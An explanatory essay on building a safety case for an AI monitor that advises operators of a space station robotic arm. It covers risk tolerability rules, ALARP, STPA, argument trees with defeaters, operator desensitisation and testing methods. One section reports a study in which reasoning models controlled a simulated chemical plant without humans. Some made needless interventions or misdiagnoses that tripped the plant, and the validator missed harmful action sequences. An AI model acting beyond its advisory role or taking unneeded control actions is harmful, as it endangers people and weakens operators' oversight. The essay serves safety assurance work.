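The simplest rule is that risk must stay below a stated number. HSE's upper limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker, and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom somebody else imposes the risk. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable for either group. For the commercial spacecraft that carry its astronauts to the International Space Station, NASA set the limit at a 1 in 270 chance that any crew member dies or suffers a permanent disability on a 210-day mission.

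If an accident kills everyone on board, NASA's limit of 1 in 270 allows each astronaut nearly four times as much risk in seven months as HSE would tolerate for a worker in a year. The two limits are compatible because Guide 51's definition allows different levels in different contexts. If the arm's safety case uses a limit from another industry, it must therefore explain why that limit fits.

An argument that a system meets a fixed limit has to cover every risk that the limit covers. HSE's figures apply to a person's total risk at work, and NASA's to the whole mission. A crew can also die in a fire or during re-entry, so comparing the arm's risk alone with either figure would be too lenient. The arm needs its own limit, set as a share of the total. If a programme with a limit of 1 in 270 per mission gave the arm 1% of it, the arm's limit would be 1 in 27,000 per mission, or 1 in 540,000 per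 session for a mission with 20 sessions. The arm's formula also combines deaths with injuries and damage, so the case has to report deaths separately before anyone can compare them with a limit on deaths.

Comparing a calculated risk with limits like these is normal practice in the process industries, but in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how it is often done. One weakness is that a fixed limit is only as good as the estimate compared with it. Before SpaceX's first flight with a crew in 2020, NASA put the risk of losing the crew at 1 in 276, just inside the limit of 1 in 270. The two figures differ by about 2%, and nobody can estimate the risk of a new spacecraft that precisely. Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, found that estimates of the Space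 Shuttle's chance of failure ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The Shuttle would have met a limit of 1 in 1,000 by the managers' estimate and failed it by the engineers'. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights.

A fixed limit also gives a team that is just below it no reason to improve, even if the next improvement is nearly free.

### As low as reasonably practicable

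Under the ALARP rule, the people responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the money, time or trouble needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE bases its guidance to inspectors on court decisions, and the idea of gross disproportion comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 judgment about a coal miner's death.

Suppose a speed limiter would cut the chance that the arm kills an astronaut from 3 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000 per session. Over 200 sessions, it would prevent 0.004 deaths on average. If the programme values preventing a death at $10 million, the benefit is $40,000. If the limiter costs $2 million, which is 50 times its benefit, the team could reasonably leave it out. If it costs $60,000, the cost is still more than the benefit, but not grossly more, so the team should fit it.

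An ALARP argument therefore has to list the options the team considered and justify each rejection. Some versions also restrict the order in which the team considers the options. Clothier and colleagues cite the framework in Australian defence aviation, which requires a hierarchy of controls similar to the Department of Defense's ranking of safeguards. They conclude that meeting a numerical criterion may not be enough. Such rankings put warning devices like the AI monitor near the bottom, so a reviewer could reasonably ask why the team didn't spend the money on a brake that cannot slip.

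NASA uses a similar rule, "as safe as reasonably practicable", for some drone flights. According to Clothier and colleagues, it requires a tolerable level of safety and evidence that any further improvement would reduce performance too much or use too many resources.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that ALARP may be both too strict and too lax for new technology. ALARP can require improvements to a system whose risk is already reasonable, and it can allow a dangerous system if nobody knows a practicable way to make it safer. The second criticism is right about ALARP on its own, but HSE's version largely avoids the problem because a company cannot use an ALARP argument for a risk in the intolerable region. A harder problem is that the team making the argument also lists the options, so any option the team overlooks or chooses to omit is never assessed. For the arm, the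 list should at least include more fixed rules, a second operator on difficult manoeuvres, and leaving the AI out.

### Comparison with a baseline

A baseline rule compares the new system with the one it replaces or changes. French railway engineers use a version called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good"). Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted a similar principle in 2017, now usually called positive risk balance. The commission held that licensing automated cars is unjustifiable unless they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Gasperski and colleagues also use a baseline rule, since their guiding principle is that the AI monitor should reduce risk relative to the same system without it.

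Requiring that a new safety device not make things worse is appealing because everyone can agree to it without agreeing on a number. A fixed limit requires the agency to say how many deaths it will tolerate, which officials are understandably reluctant to do.

The argument must estimate both risks under the same conditions, which is difficult. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. A robotaxi that keeps to safer roads could therefore have a lower death rate than the average human driver without driving any better. The paper also describes a "risk subsidy" from other safety features. If a fleet of automated cars had a death rate 10% below average entirely because every car has automatic emergency braking,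 the computer driver could still be worse than a human driving the same car.

The team could also credit the AI monitor with improvements that come from other changes. If the monitor is introduced with a clearer display and a week of retraining, and operators then catch more faults, the display and the training may account for the whole improvement. The team can avoid this mistake by taking the words "the same system without it" literally and using the new display and the retrained operators, with the AI switched off, as the comparison.

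Operators who have relied on the AI for five years may be worse at manual review than they were before. Measuring the baseline by switching the AI off at that point would make the baseline look dangerous and the AI look valuable, even if the AI had caused the decline. The case should define the baseline as the operation when operators still regularly reviewed telemetry without the AI.

Accident records are too limited to make this comparison. Koopman and Widen noted in early 2024 that American drivers had about one fatality per 74 million miles, while robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. There is even less data for the arm. MDA Space reports a 100% mission success rate for its robots in orbit, but that gives little information about how often accidents happen. The comparison has to rest on models and tests, and errors in those do not always cancel out.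 If joints fail less often than the team believes, the benefit of catching failures shrinks, while the harm from false alarms stays about the same. A monitor that is calculated to reduce risk could therefore increase it because of one wrong estimate, even though that estimate is used on both sides of the comparison.

A baseline rule also leaves open how large the improvement should be. Koopman and Widen cite a survey by Liu and colleagues in which people found automated cars tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as a human driver, and broadly acceptable only at about a hundred times. They contrast this with a report by Kalra and Groves that popularised the view that 10% better is enough to justify deployment. The arm study's principle uses the word "reduce" without setting a minimum. The reduction should at least be larger than the uncertainty in the two estimates.

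### Lower risk and tolerable risk are different claims

Let B be the risk in the baseline system, M the risk with the AI monitor, and T the highest tolerable risk, all in the same units. The guiding principle requires M < B, while Guide 51's definition of safety requires M ≤ T, and neither condition implies the other.

Suppose the arm's brakes are so worn that no agency would let an astronaut near it. A monitor that catches half of the failures reduces the risk, perhaps by a lot, so M is less than B and the guiding principle is satisfied. But the arm is still not safe to use, because M is greater than T.

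In the opposite case, a system increases the total risk but keeps it below the limit, which is easier to overlook because nothing looks wrong. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines a city in which every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. Society licenses 18-year-olds, so it evidently tolerates that standard of driving from some people. But the roads would be more dangerous than they are now, because most drivers today are older and better. Similarly, an AI monitor could add a few false alarms to a very safe operation, raising the total risk but leaving it well below the limit.

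The team can close this gap by also showing that the baseline was tolerable. If B ≤ T and M < B, then M < T. This is probably the easiest argument to make for the arm, because an agency that already operates it has presumably accepted its risk. Gasperski and colleagues do not state a tolerable level in their presentation, and their principle makes most sense if the baseline is assumed to be tolerable. That assumption needs its own evidence, because an agency's acceptance covers particular missions, a certain number of sessions and equipment of a certain age. If the AI monitor lets operators run twice as many sessions, or allows work that managers used to consider too dangerous, the old acceptance no longer covers the new operation. Clothier and colleagues add that a safety case must show how the operation will keep meeting its safety objective throughout its life.

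There are two reasons to keep the requirement that the monitor reduce risk, rather than ask only for a tolerable result. The first is that a monitor that slightly increases a very small risk would be hard to justify under ALARP, even if saving hundreds of hours of tedious work may make it worthwhile, because manual review is a practicable safeguard that the operators already have. The second, simpler reason is that the monitor is meant to catch dangerous faults, and if the team can't show that it reduces risk, they probably don't understand it well enough to be sure that the increase is slight.

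### When risk moves from one group to another

A system that reduces an already tolerable overall risk may still be unacceptable to the people whose own risk rises. Koopman asks readers to imagine robotaxis that eliminate passenger deaths but triple pedestrian deaths. The US had 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022, so there would be about 22,600. Total road deaths would fall by more than 40% from the current level of roughly 40,000, but people who could not afford the robotaxis would be much more likely to die as pedestrians.

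Koopman opposes fixing this by giving pedestrian deaths more weight in the total. People would disagree about the weights, and any weighted total would still let a large enough gain for one group outweigh a loss to another. He instead proposes "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term for setting a threshold of acceptability and looking for an option that meets it. Each safety requirement gets its own threshold, the people affected have a say in setting it, and a good result on one requirement cannot make up for failure on another. Similarly, a person in a sealed room needs both air and water, and extra air does not help if the water runs out.

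Positive risk balance remains one of Koopman's constraints. Others are that no identifiable group of road users faces a substantial increase in risk, that cars drive defensively, and that they obey the rules of the road unless they have a good reason not to. Koopman and Widen add that a company should not use a human as a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for the person nearest to a machine who takes the blame when it fails. For the arm, this would rule out a company arriving at a low risk in its case by assuming that operators will catch whatever the AI misses, and then blaming them when they don't.

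British regulation already provides some of this protection. HSE's upper limit protects each individual however much others would benefit, and ALARP weighs costs and benefits only below that limit. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* also recognises that society may want to control risks that offend its sense of "equity and fairness". Koopman's rule is stricter because an increase in one group's risk can be grounds for objection even when that risk stays below the limit.

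A constraint can block a change that would save lives overall, and Koopman accepts this. He expects that a system that meets the constraints but saves somewhat fewer lives will win acceptance first, and that engineers can improve the total later. That is partly a prediction about the public, and it doesn't show that giving up the extra lives saved would be right. A constraint against moving risk between groups also depends on how finely people divide them. If the groups are small enough, almost any change makes one of them worse off, so the case has to name the groups before anyone sees the results.

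Whether the jolts from extra emergency stops would break such a constraint depends on who rides on the arm. If the crew take turns outside, they all benefit from the safer station and share the jolts, so the risk that has moved from the station to the arm may still fall on the same people. If only two of the crew go outside, those two bear nearly all of the new risk for everyone's benefit. A reasonable constraint for the arm would be that no crew member's risk over the whole mission rises noticeably above the baseline. The separate figure for astronauts outside would help show whether the monitor meets it.

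### Safety as control

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when a system fails to enforce constraints on its own behaviour, such as "the arm must not move into a space that an astronaut occupies". Each controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a model of what it controls, and feedback keeps the model up to date. If the model is wrong, the controller can issue a dangerous command even if no part has broken.

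Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, is a standard example. Investigators concluded that the jolt of the legs unfolding probably produced a false touchdown signal, and that the software then shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. The legs, sensors and software all did what their designers specified, so an analysis of how often each part fails would have missed the danger.

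An analyst using Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for four kinds of unsafe control action. On the arm, an operator might fail to stop it when a brake slips, stop a healthy arm violently, send the right command too late, or end a slow manoeuvre before the astronaut is clear. The analyst then asks what could cause each one. A false alarm is an obvious answer, because it leads the operator to believe that a healthy arm is faulty. The analysis produces requirements for the display and the procedures without estimating any probabilities. Leveson considers this an advantage, since she doubts that anyone can give meaningful probabilities for software errors or human decisions, and a low guess can persuade a team to ignore a real hazard.

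But constraints still need thresholds. "The operator must not stop a healthy arm so hard that it injures an astronaut" doesn't specify how hard that is, and training cannot ensure that operators will never do it, so someone has to decide how rare it must be. Constraints can also conflict. The operator should stop the arm quickly if a brake is slipping, but gently if an astronaut is on the arm. When both are true, the operator needs to know which matters more, and that depends on how likely each kind of harm is and how bad it would be.

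Gregorian and Yoo needed a way to set priorities when they applied STPA to military projects. They combined STPA with a new risk matrix to help decision-makers determine how serious each risk is, and used the effectiveness of the safeguards as a proxy for probability. This avoids guessing how often an operator will make a mistake. The proxy is rough, however, because a good safeguard against a common fault can leave more risk than a poor safeguard against a very rare fault.

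Leveson's approach works best where engineers can enforce a constraint directly, for example with software that blocks a command for a violent stop while an astronaut is on the arm. The reviewer can then examine that software instead of estimating how often operators would send the command. Engineers cannot make an operator believe a true alarm in the same way, so for that part of the loop the case still needs a risk estimate and a tolerable level to compare it with.

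## Turning the definition into an argument

Gasperski and colleagues divide their top-level claim about the arm's AI monitor into two branches, "Bounded Actions" and "Net Reduction in Safety Risk". The tree below uses their labels, but the full sentences are a reconstruction. The two claims under "no anomaly present" are also a reconstruction, made by dividing that case in the same way as the other case.

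- Top-level claim: operators can safely use the AI monitor when they operate the arm.
  - Bounded actions: the monitor can affect the arm only through what operators read on the display.
  - Net reduction in safety risk: total safety risk is lower with the monitor than without it.
    - Anomaly present
      - True positive: when the monitor reports a real anomaly, the arm reaches a safe state in time more often than it would have without the report.
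      - False negative: when the monitor misses a real anomaly, the fixed rules and the operators catch it as often as they would have without the monitor.
    - No anomaly present
      - False positive: when the monitor raises a false alarm, operators rarely respond in a way that causes harm.
      - True negative: when the monitor is correctly silent, operators drive the arm as carefully as before.

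### Evidence and doubts for each outcome

Testers could support the true-positive claim by replaying recorded faults in a simulator, with the AI on for some operators and off for others, and timing how long the arm takes to reach a safe state. One defeater is that the monitor may report only faults that the fixed rules would have reported anyway, in which case it could have excellent recall without affecting risk.

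For the false-negative claim, testers can hide the AI's alarm on a real fault and record whether the operator still finds the fault. The obvious defeater is complacency, since an operator who trusts the monitor may take the absence of an alarm as an all-clear and check less. A fair test of complacency compares operators with and without the AI on the same faults. Suppose that without the AI, 30 of every 100 anomalies go unmitigated. With the AI, the monitor misses ten of the 100, and six of those ten go unmitigated. That 60% failure rate could reflect complacency, but if the monitor missed the ten hardest anomalies, operators working without it might have failed on the same six.

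The evidence for the false-positive claim is the number of false alarms per session and a record of how operators respond to them in a simulator. A reviewer could object that operators may respond calmly to a false alarm in the simulator, where nobody can be hurt, but brake hard when they think a colleague on a real arm is in danger.

The true-negative claim covers sessions in which nothing is wrong and the monitor has reported nothing. It is worth stating because most sessions are like this, so even a small change in operators' behaviour could matter. The defeater is that operators feel reassured by a quiet monitor and start to move a healthy arm faster or closer to the hull. Logs of the arm's speed and its distance from the station, with the AI on and off, would show whether they drive differently.

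Nearly all of the benefit has to come from true positives. The system's silence can help a little if it leads an operator to drop a mistaken hunch, but it does harm if the hunch was right. A false alarm has no safety benefit. The case therefore has to show that the gain from true positives is larger than the losses from the other outcomes, since it can't show an improvement for every outcome.

### How the wording shapes the tree

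If the definition of safety risk left out "harmful operator actions", an injury caused by a false alarm would not count, so the assurance case would not have to prove anything about a healthy arm. False alarms would matter only because they teach operators to ignore true ones.

The word "unmitigated" has a similar effect on the other half of the tree. Without it, safety risk would be the likelihood and severity of anomalies, which a monitor cannot change because it does not stop joints from wearing out. A sensible team would probably read the definition as meaning undetected anomalies, and then high recall would seem to be enough. With "unmitigated" in the definition, the chance that harm follows depends on what happens after the alarm as well:

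u = recall × (chance that a reported anomaly goes unmitigated) + (1 − recall) × (chance that a missed anomaly goes unmitigated)

Here u is the chance that an anomaly goes unmitigated, as in the formula for safety risk. Suppose again that u is 30% without the AI. A monitor with 90% recall, whose operators fail on 10% of reported anomalies and 60% of missed ones, reduces u to 15%. Now suppose that engineers raise recall to 95% by making the monitor more sensitive, and the extra false alarms make operators so sceptical that they fail on 30% of reported anomalies. Then u is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.6, or 31.5%, which is slightly worse than with no AI, even though the monitor's recall has improved.

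The argument has a single branch about net reduction because the definition includes the word "combined." Without that word, a team could report a decrease in unmitigated anomalies and an increase in harmful actions separately, without saying which change was larger.

### The desensitised operator

Casey and colleagues raise the possibility that frequent false alarms may desensitise the operator. This doubt belongs under the true-positive claim, because the harm occurs when an operator ignores a real fault.

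*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests answering a rebutting defeater such as this one with its negation, in this case the claim that operators do not become desensitised. That claim is too broad for one piece of evidence to support, so the team might split it into the claims that false alarms are infrequent and that operators still act on true reports when false alarms occur at that rate.

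In an invented example, the team adjusts the monitor until it raises one false alarm every five sessions. The team then runs a trial in which 12 operators each work 30 simulated sessions and see 72 false alarms in total. Testers also insert 60 real faults. The monitor reports all of them, and the operators deal with 57 in time. A team would be pleased with these results.

A reviewer could still object that the trial lasted six weeks and desensitisation may take a year, or that the false-alarm rate may rise as the arm ages. The team can at least partly answer both objections with a longer trial and with recordings from a worn arm.

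A harder objection is that operators in the trial had good reason to take every alarm seriously, because 60 of the 132 were real. If real anomalies occur once in 100 sessions in service, operators will see 20 false alarms for each true one. Even an accurate trial could therefore reveal little about how people behave when about 95% of alarms are false. A trial with anomalies at the real rate would lose most of those that testers need to observe, and collecting 60 would take 6,000 sessions.

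The team could insert artificial faults into live sessions, just as airports add images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. This would keep operators alert and let the team measure their responses. However, each artificial fault is also a false alarm, and an operator might respond with a dangerous manoeuvre unless the display reveals the test in time.

Training is another possible answer. Gasperski and colleagues include a training manual as evidence in their sample of the human factors argument. But a manual that instructs operators to check every alarm isn't evidence that they still do so after a year of false alarms.

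Some doubt therefore remains, and the team has to record it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a form for this purpose, with six questions about each defeater. A card for the desensitised operator might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is in doubt? | The claim that operators act on true reports in time |
| Why does it matter? | Most of the monitor's benefit depends on it |
| Who reviewed it? | Two operators, a human factors specialist and an astronaut |
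| When could it arise? | After months in which nearly every alarm was false |
| Where could it arise? | At the ground display, especially during busy manoeuvres |
| How will the team respond, and what risk remains? | Log how long operators take to open each alarm, and reopen the argument if the typical time doubles. Nobody has yet observed operators for longer than six weeks |

The last entry turns a doubt the team could not settle before deployment into something it can measure afterwards. This doesn't reduce the doubt, so whoever approves the monitor has to decide whether to proceed despite it.

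The real argument still contained a reply marked "undeveloped" in September 2025. In their December abstract, Casey and colleagues add the wording of the desensitisation defeater, but they describe the evaluation as still in progress and reach no conclusion on whether the monitor reduces risk.

### What the monitor is able to do

The bounded-actions claim holds as long as the AI can only advise. Engineers could support it with a network design that gives the AI's computer no route to the software that commands the arm, and with tests in which they try to send a command anyway. MDA Space (2025) lists "action overrides" and the transmission of critical commands among the safety-critical functions of ground systems. Engineers can isolate the monitor from both, but not from the display, which is also safety-critical.

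The most plausible defeater for the bounded-actions claim is that the monitor could disable another safeguard without sending the arm any command. For example, its messages could push a rule-based alarm off the screen, or its software could freeze the display. The claim should therefore also state that the monitor cannot hide, delay or alter the fixed rules' alarms or the telemetry.

Advice can also come close to control. An operator told that a joint is unusually warm still has to decide what to do, but one told to "stop the arm now", with ten seconds to respond, has little left to decide. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) observes that people who partly automate tasks such as driving or medical diagnosis have often made human oversight a central safeguard. For the arm, that safeguard works only if operators have the time and information to disagree with the monitor's advice.

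The argument for net reduction depends on the bounded-actions claim, because the four outcomes cover every case only if the monitor can do nothing except raise an alarm or stay silent. An AI that could also move the arm might detect a fault correctly but respond badly, and none of the four outcomes describes that.

The definition of safety risk has the same limitation, because it counts only harmful actions by the operator. If an AI controlling the arm swung a working joint into an astronaut, the accident would not count, because the equipment had no anomaly and the operator took no action. A team that gave the monitor any control would first have to change the definition to "harmful actions by the operator or the monitor".

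### A reasoning model in control of a plant

In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (August 2026), Alhazmi tested an AI with this kind of authority on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that is a common benchmark in control engineering. A reasoning model, which is a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, supervised the plant's ordinary automatic controls with no human in the loop.

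When an alarm sounded, and at regular intervals, the model received a summary of the plant's condition and returned a diagnosis and one proposed action. It could change a control target within set limits, switch on a protective component engineers had built in advance, run an approved procedure, do nothing, or shut the plant down in an orderly way. It could not move a valve directly. A separate program, the validator, compared each proposal with fixed limits. For changes to targets or components, it also simulated the next six hours and rejected the action if it looked more dangerous than doing nothing.

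Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each. With only the ordinary controls, the plant reached a danger limit and tripped (shut down automatically) in 15 of the 39 runs. With the main model, Claude Sonnet-5 at high reasoning effort, it stayed within every limit in all 39 runs, and did so again after Alhazmi removed the validator.

Alhazmi concludes that these results contradict the view that language models are too erratic to rely on in safety-critical control. The results are evidence against that view, but they would not support a strong safety claim. Even if all 39 runs were independent, 39 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7% (at 95% confidence), and three runs of the same scenario are not fully independent. A fixed table of rules also prevented all 15 trips, although it identified the cause in only two cases, while the model identified it in all 15. Alhazmi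 acknowledges that the study covers one simulated process and does not compare the model with human operators.

The failures are more useful for thinking about the arm. Alhazmi tested four configurations of three models, and 3 of the 156 runs ended in a trip. In one, a model misdiagnosed a chemical feed problem as a sticking valve. In another, a model intervened in a disturbance that the ordinary controls would have handled. In the third, a model made a correct diagnosis and then abandoned it. The validator had accepted every action that contributed to these trips. In at least two of the runs, the danger came from a series of actions that each looked acceptable, and the validator checked only one action at a time. An arm could similarly hit an astronaut at the end of a series of movements that each stayed within its limits.

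Removing the validator is also a weak test of whether it would stop a dangerous action. In the main runs, the simulation check never rejected anything, and the fixed limits stopped only three proposals, all at or barely beyond a limit. The experiment does show that the main model did not need the validator in these scenarios.

The models also intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no action, though only one of those interventions caused a trip. The arm's monitor is advisory, so an operator would have to act on a needless warning before anything moved. If the monitor could command the arm directly, a needless command would move it at once, and the safety case would need evidence about unnecessary actions, which it doesn't need under the present bounded-actions claim.

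### Comparative and threshold arguments

The net-reduction branch is a comparative argument because it claims that risk is lower with the monitor than without it. A threshold argument claims that risk is below a stated level. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the automotive standard ISO 26262 defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". The standard therefore calls for a threshold argument.

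The two forms produce different trees. For a threshold argument about the arm, the team would list every hazard, such as a slipping brake, a dropped load or a badly planned path, and give each a share of the permitted risk. If the list is complete and each hazard stays within its share, the total must be within the limit. For a comparative argument, the team has to list only what the monitor changes, so it can leave out the badly planned path. This list is shorter, but it has to include slow changes such as operators losing practice at manual review.

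*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in arguments that an AI is "no worse than baseline". The baseline is often people or software that nobody formally certified, so the argument relies less on deduction and more on statistics. This applies to the arm, because its baseline includes manual review, and the team would have to measure how many anomalies the reviewers catch. But a threshold argument also depends on estimates, such as how often a brake slips, and the arithmetic at the top of the tree can make them look more certain than they are.

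A comparative tree divided by outcome also doesn't easily show who gets hurt. Koopman objects that a lower total can hide a shift of risk onto one group, so the tree needs a separate claim about this, for example that the monitor does not raise the risk to astronauts outside. If the top-level claim is that the arm is safe, the tree also needs a claim that the baseline was previously accepted. Lee and colleagues expect real safety cases to mix types of argument, and adding a threshold claim to the arm's tree would be a sensible way to do this.

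### Writing the argument during development

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group calls a claim that has no evidence yet an "aspirational claim". A finished safety case should contain few of these, but they are useful during development because each one identifies a test to run. Gasperski and colleagues use their argument this way, to organise and motivate testing of the AI model, and they review human factors research as part of the same project.

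Writing the argument early can also change the design. Joyce and colleagues teach engineers to build an argument as a series of questions, including "What doubts do I have?" and then how the design addresses them. If the team thinks of the desensitised operator while the monitor is still a prototype, it can raise the alarm threshold, group repeated alarms or make the display explain each one. If the doubt comes up a week before launch, a warning in the training manual may be the only practical response.

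The argument will also need revision after launch. Joyce and colleagues expect machine learning to shorten the time between software changes from years to months or even weeks. A new version of the model may have better recall but more false alarms, and the simulator trial with the old version would no longer support the claim about operators. A team that keeps its argument up to date can find the affected claims quickly.

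A disadvantage is that the team may grow attached to an argument it has been building for years, and may choose tests because they fit the existing claims. The working group warns that aspirational claims can become "self-fulfilling prophecies" unless someone reviews them critically and looks for counter-evidence.

### Confirmation bias

People usually write a safety case because they want permission to use the system, so they have a reason to look for evidence in its favour. This applies to the arm study too, where Gasperski and colleagues end their presentation with the benefits that MDA Space expects from the project, including less downtime and lower costs. This doesn't make their argument wrong, but a reader should want to know who tried to refute it.

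Defeaters are a partial answer, because an unanswered defeater is harder to overlook than a missing paragraph in a long report. In its September presentation, the team showed specialists in software assurance a part of its argument marked "undeveloped", which is a good sign.

The people who write the claims can also write the defeaters, and they may choose ones they already know how to answer. They also decide when to stop. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes an "Assumed OK" symbol, which ends a line of argument when the answer to a defeater seems obvious. Without some such symbol, no argument would ever end. However, the Nimrod team's belief that the aircraft was safe anyway would also have seemed obvious to them.

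Other people can supply doubts that the team would not think of. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes workshops for finding defeaters. For the arm, the most useful participants would probably be operators who have worked with unreliable alarms and astronauts who have ridden on the arm. A language model can generate more defeaters, but some may refer to a sensor that the arm does not have, so an engineer has to check them.

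The team can also record, before it sees the evidence, which results would count against its claim. In the invented trial, operators dealt with 57 of 60 reported faults in time. If they had dealt with only 50, a hopeful team might have blamed the simulator and kept the claim. That would have been harder if the team had written next to the defeater, before the trial, that any result below 54 would count against the monitor.

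## Testing whether the monitor detects anomalies

The AI model affects the formula for safety risk through u, the chance that an anomaly goes unmitigated, and g, which includes the number of false alarms per session. The team therefore has to measure recall for each type and severity of anomaly, and count false alarms per session. It has to do both under the arm's actual operating conditions, including loads, temperatures, speeds and wear.

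An average cannot replace these figures. Suppose a test set contains 95 worn bearings and five slipping brakes. A monitor that reports 94 of the bearings and two of the brakes has a recall of 96%, and so does one that reports 91 of the bearings and all five brakes. The second monitor is much safer, because a slipping brake leaves operators far less time to respond than a worn bearing.

*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) gives a more useful breakdown. It reports how well a program detects faults in reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn a satellite, for four types of fault at three levels of urgency. The program recognised 99.6% of faults as faults of some kind. It classified 6.7% of the mild cases of one type as healthy, and these made up nearly all the misses. It never classified a fault of the highest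 urgency as healthy, but for one type it rated 14.4% of the most urgent cases a level too low. On the arm, that kind of error might lead an operator to wait when they needed to act immediately.

The program also classified 98.1% of healthy recordings correctly. To convert such a figure into false alarms per session, the team needs to know how many separate judgements the monitor makes each session. An error rate of 1.9% means about one false alarm per session if the monitor makes 50 judgements, and about 95 if it makes 5,000.

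Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is even less useful because most of the data are normal. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods on recorded satellite telemetry. On a small set of channels, a graph attention network, which learns how sensor readings relate to one another, had the highest accuracy of the five, 89.8%, but found only 1.15% of the anomalies. The paper's formula for accuracy can never give a result higher than recall, the share of anomalies found, so the 89.8% probably refers to individual moments instead of whole anomalies. In that case, about a tenth of the moments were anomalous, and a program that never raised an alarm would also have scored nearly 90%.

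### Metamorphic testing

A tester normally needs to know the right answer to each test, but the right answer for a new recording of the arm may be unknown. In metamorphic testing, the tester instead takes a recording that the model has already classified correctly, changes it in a known way, and checks that the model's output changes or stays the same as expected. Engineers write down each expectation as a metamorphic relation.

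Gasperski and colleagues identify 15 relations for the arm study and treat them as a kind of functional requirement, which partly makes up for a machine learning model's lack of a specification. Relation 12 starts with a healthy recording that the model has judged correctly. The tester adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to one of the model's inputs, Input A, and the model should report an anomaly. In another relation, the tester adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.25, and the model should still report no anomaly. Together, the two relations specify roughly how much noise the model should tolerate.

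In September 2025 the team showed preliminary results for five relations. In four of them, a healthy recording should still count as healthy after a small change:

- a shift of one second in the timing
- a shift of 0.1 units in Input B
- weak noise in Input A
- weak noise in Input B

The remaining relation adds random outliers to 5% of the data in both inputs, and the model should then report an anomaly. The study's highest-quality models failed 30 of 150 tests on each of the five relations.

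All five counts are the same, which is odd, and Gasperski and colleagues do not explain why. A model that is too sensitive would fail the tests with small changes but pass the one with outliers, and a model that is not sensitive enough would do the reverse, so neither fault accounts for all five counts. The number may come from how the team set up the tests. If it ran 30 recordings through each of five models, for instance, one model failing every time would produce exactly 30 failures. This is only a guess, but the cause matters because one bad model could be dropped, whereas a weakness in all five would need more work.

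A failure on one of the small changes is a false alarm, but a 20% failure rate does not mean operators would see false alarms in 20% of healthy sessions, because the testers chose the changes and nobody has shown how often real telemetry varies in the same way. The expectation may also be wrong, since a one-second delay could be a real symptom if a brake is supposed to grip within half a second. Gasperski and colleagues conclude only that the relations can reveal inconsistencies between what an engineer expects of a model and what it does, which seems about right.

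These relations also contribute little to an estimate of recall. They all start with a healthy recording, so they do not check whether a model that detects a slipping brake still detects it when the signal is noisier. The team could easily write a relation that does, but it would apply only to brakes the model had already detected, so passes could not show how many slipping brakes the model had missed.

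### Proof instead of examples

Metamorphic testing tries particular changes, whereas formal verification can cover every change within stated bounds. Longuet and colleagues used the verification tool Marabou on the two small neural networks in their program, each with a single hidden layer of ten neurons. For a given set of bounds, Marabou either proves that no input within them changes the network's answer or finds an input that does.

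They could not verify the whole program, because the stage that processes the data before it reaches the networks is too complicated for existing tools. Instead they altered each recording ten times, ran the altered copies through that stage, and drew bounds around the ten results. The proof covers everything inside those bounds, but an eleventh copy could fall outside them. (With 100 copies instead of ten, the bounds grew only about 2% wider.)

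When Longuet and colleagues removed up to half the measurements, the networks' results for most classes did not change radically. Rescaling the signal by more than 2% strongly affected the results, though mostly by changing the urgency level. When rescaling changed whether the network reported a fault, the network was more likely to miss a real fault than to raise a false alarm. This suggests a defeater for the arm's case, that the monitor detects a fault *unless someone has recalibrated the sensor*.

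The European Space Agency (ESA) is working with KP Labs and Airbus on guidelines for verifying machine learning in space, with satellite telemetry as one of three test cases. They hope to extend the machine learning handbook that accompanies the European space standards. The project started in April 2025, and ESA lists two conference presentations on telemetry from spring 2026. If the guidelines become established practice, a team like the one working on the arm would have more specific guidance than the software standards provide.

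### Combinatorial testing

Some weaknesses appear only when several conditions coincide. A monitor might detect a slipping brake when either the load is heavy or the joint is cold, but miss it when both are true. Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Combinatorial testing, which researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed, instead covers every combination of t conditions, where t is a small number.

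Suppose that the arm can be slow or fast, its load light or heavy, and its joint cold or warm. There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough for t = 2:

| Test | Speed | Load | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow | Light | Warm |
| 2 | Slow | Heavy | Cold |
| 3 | Fast | Heavy | Warm |
| 4 | Fast | Light | Cold |

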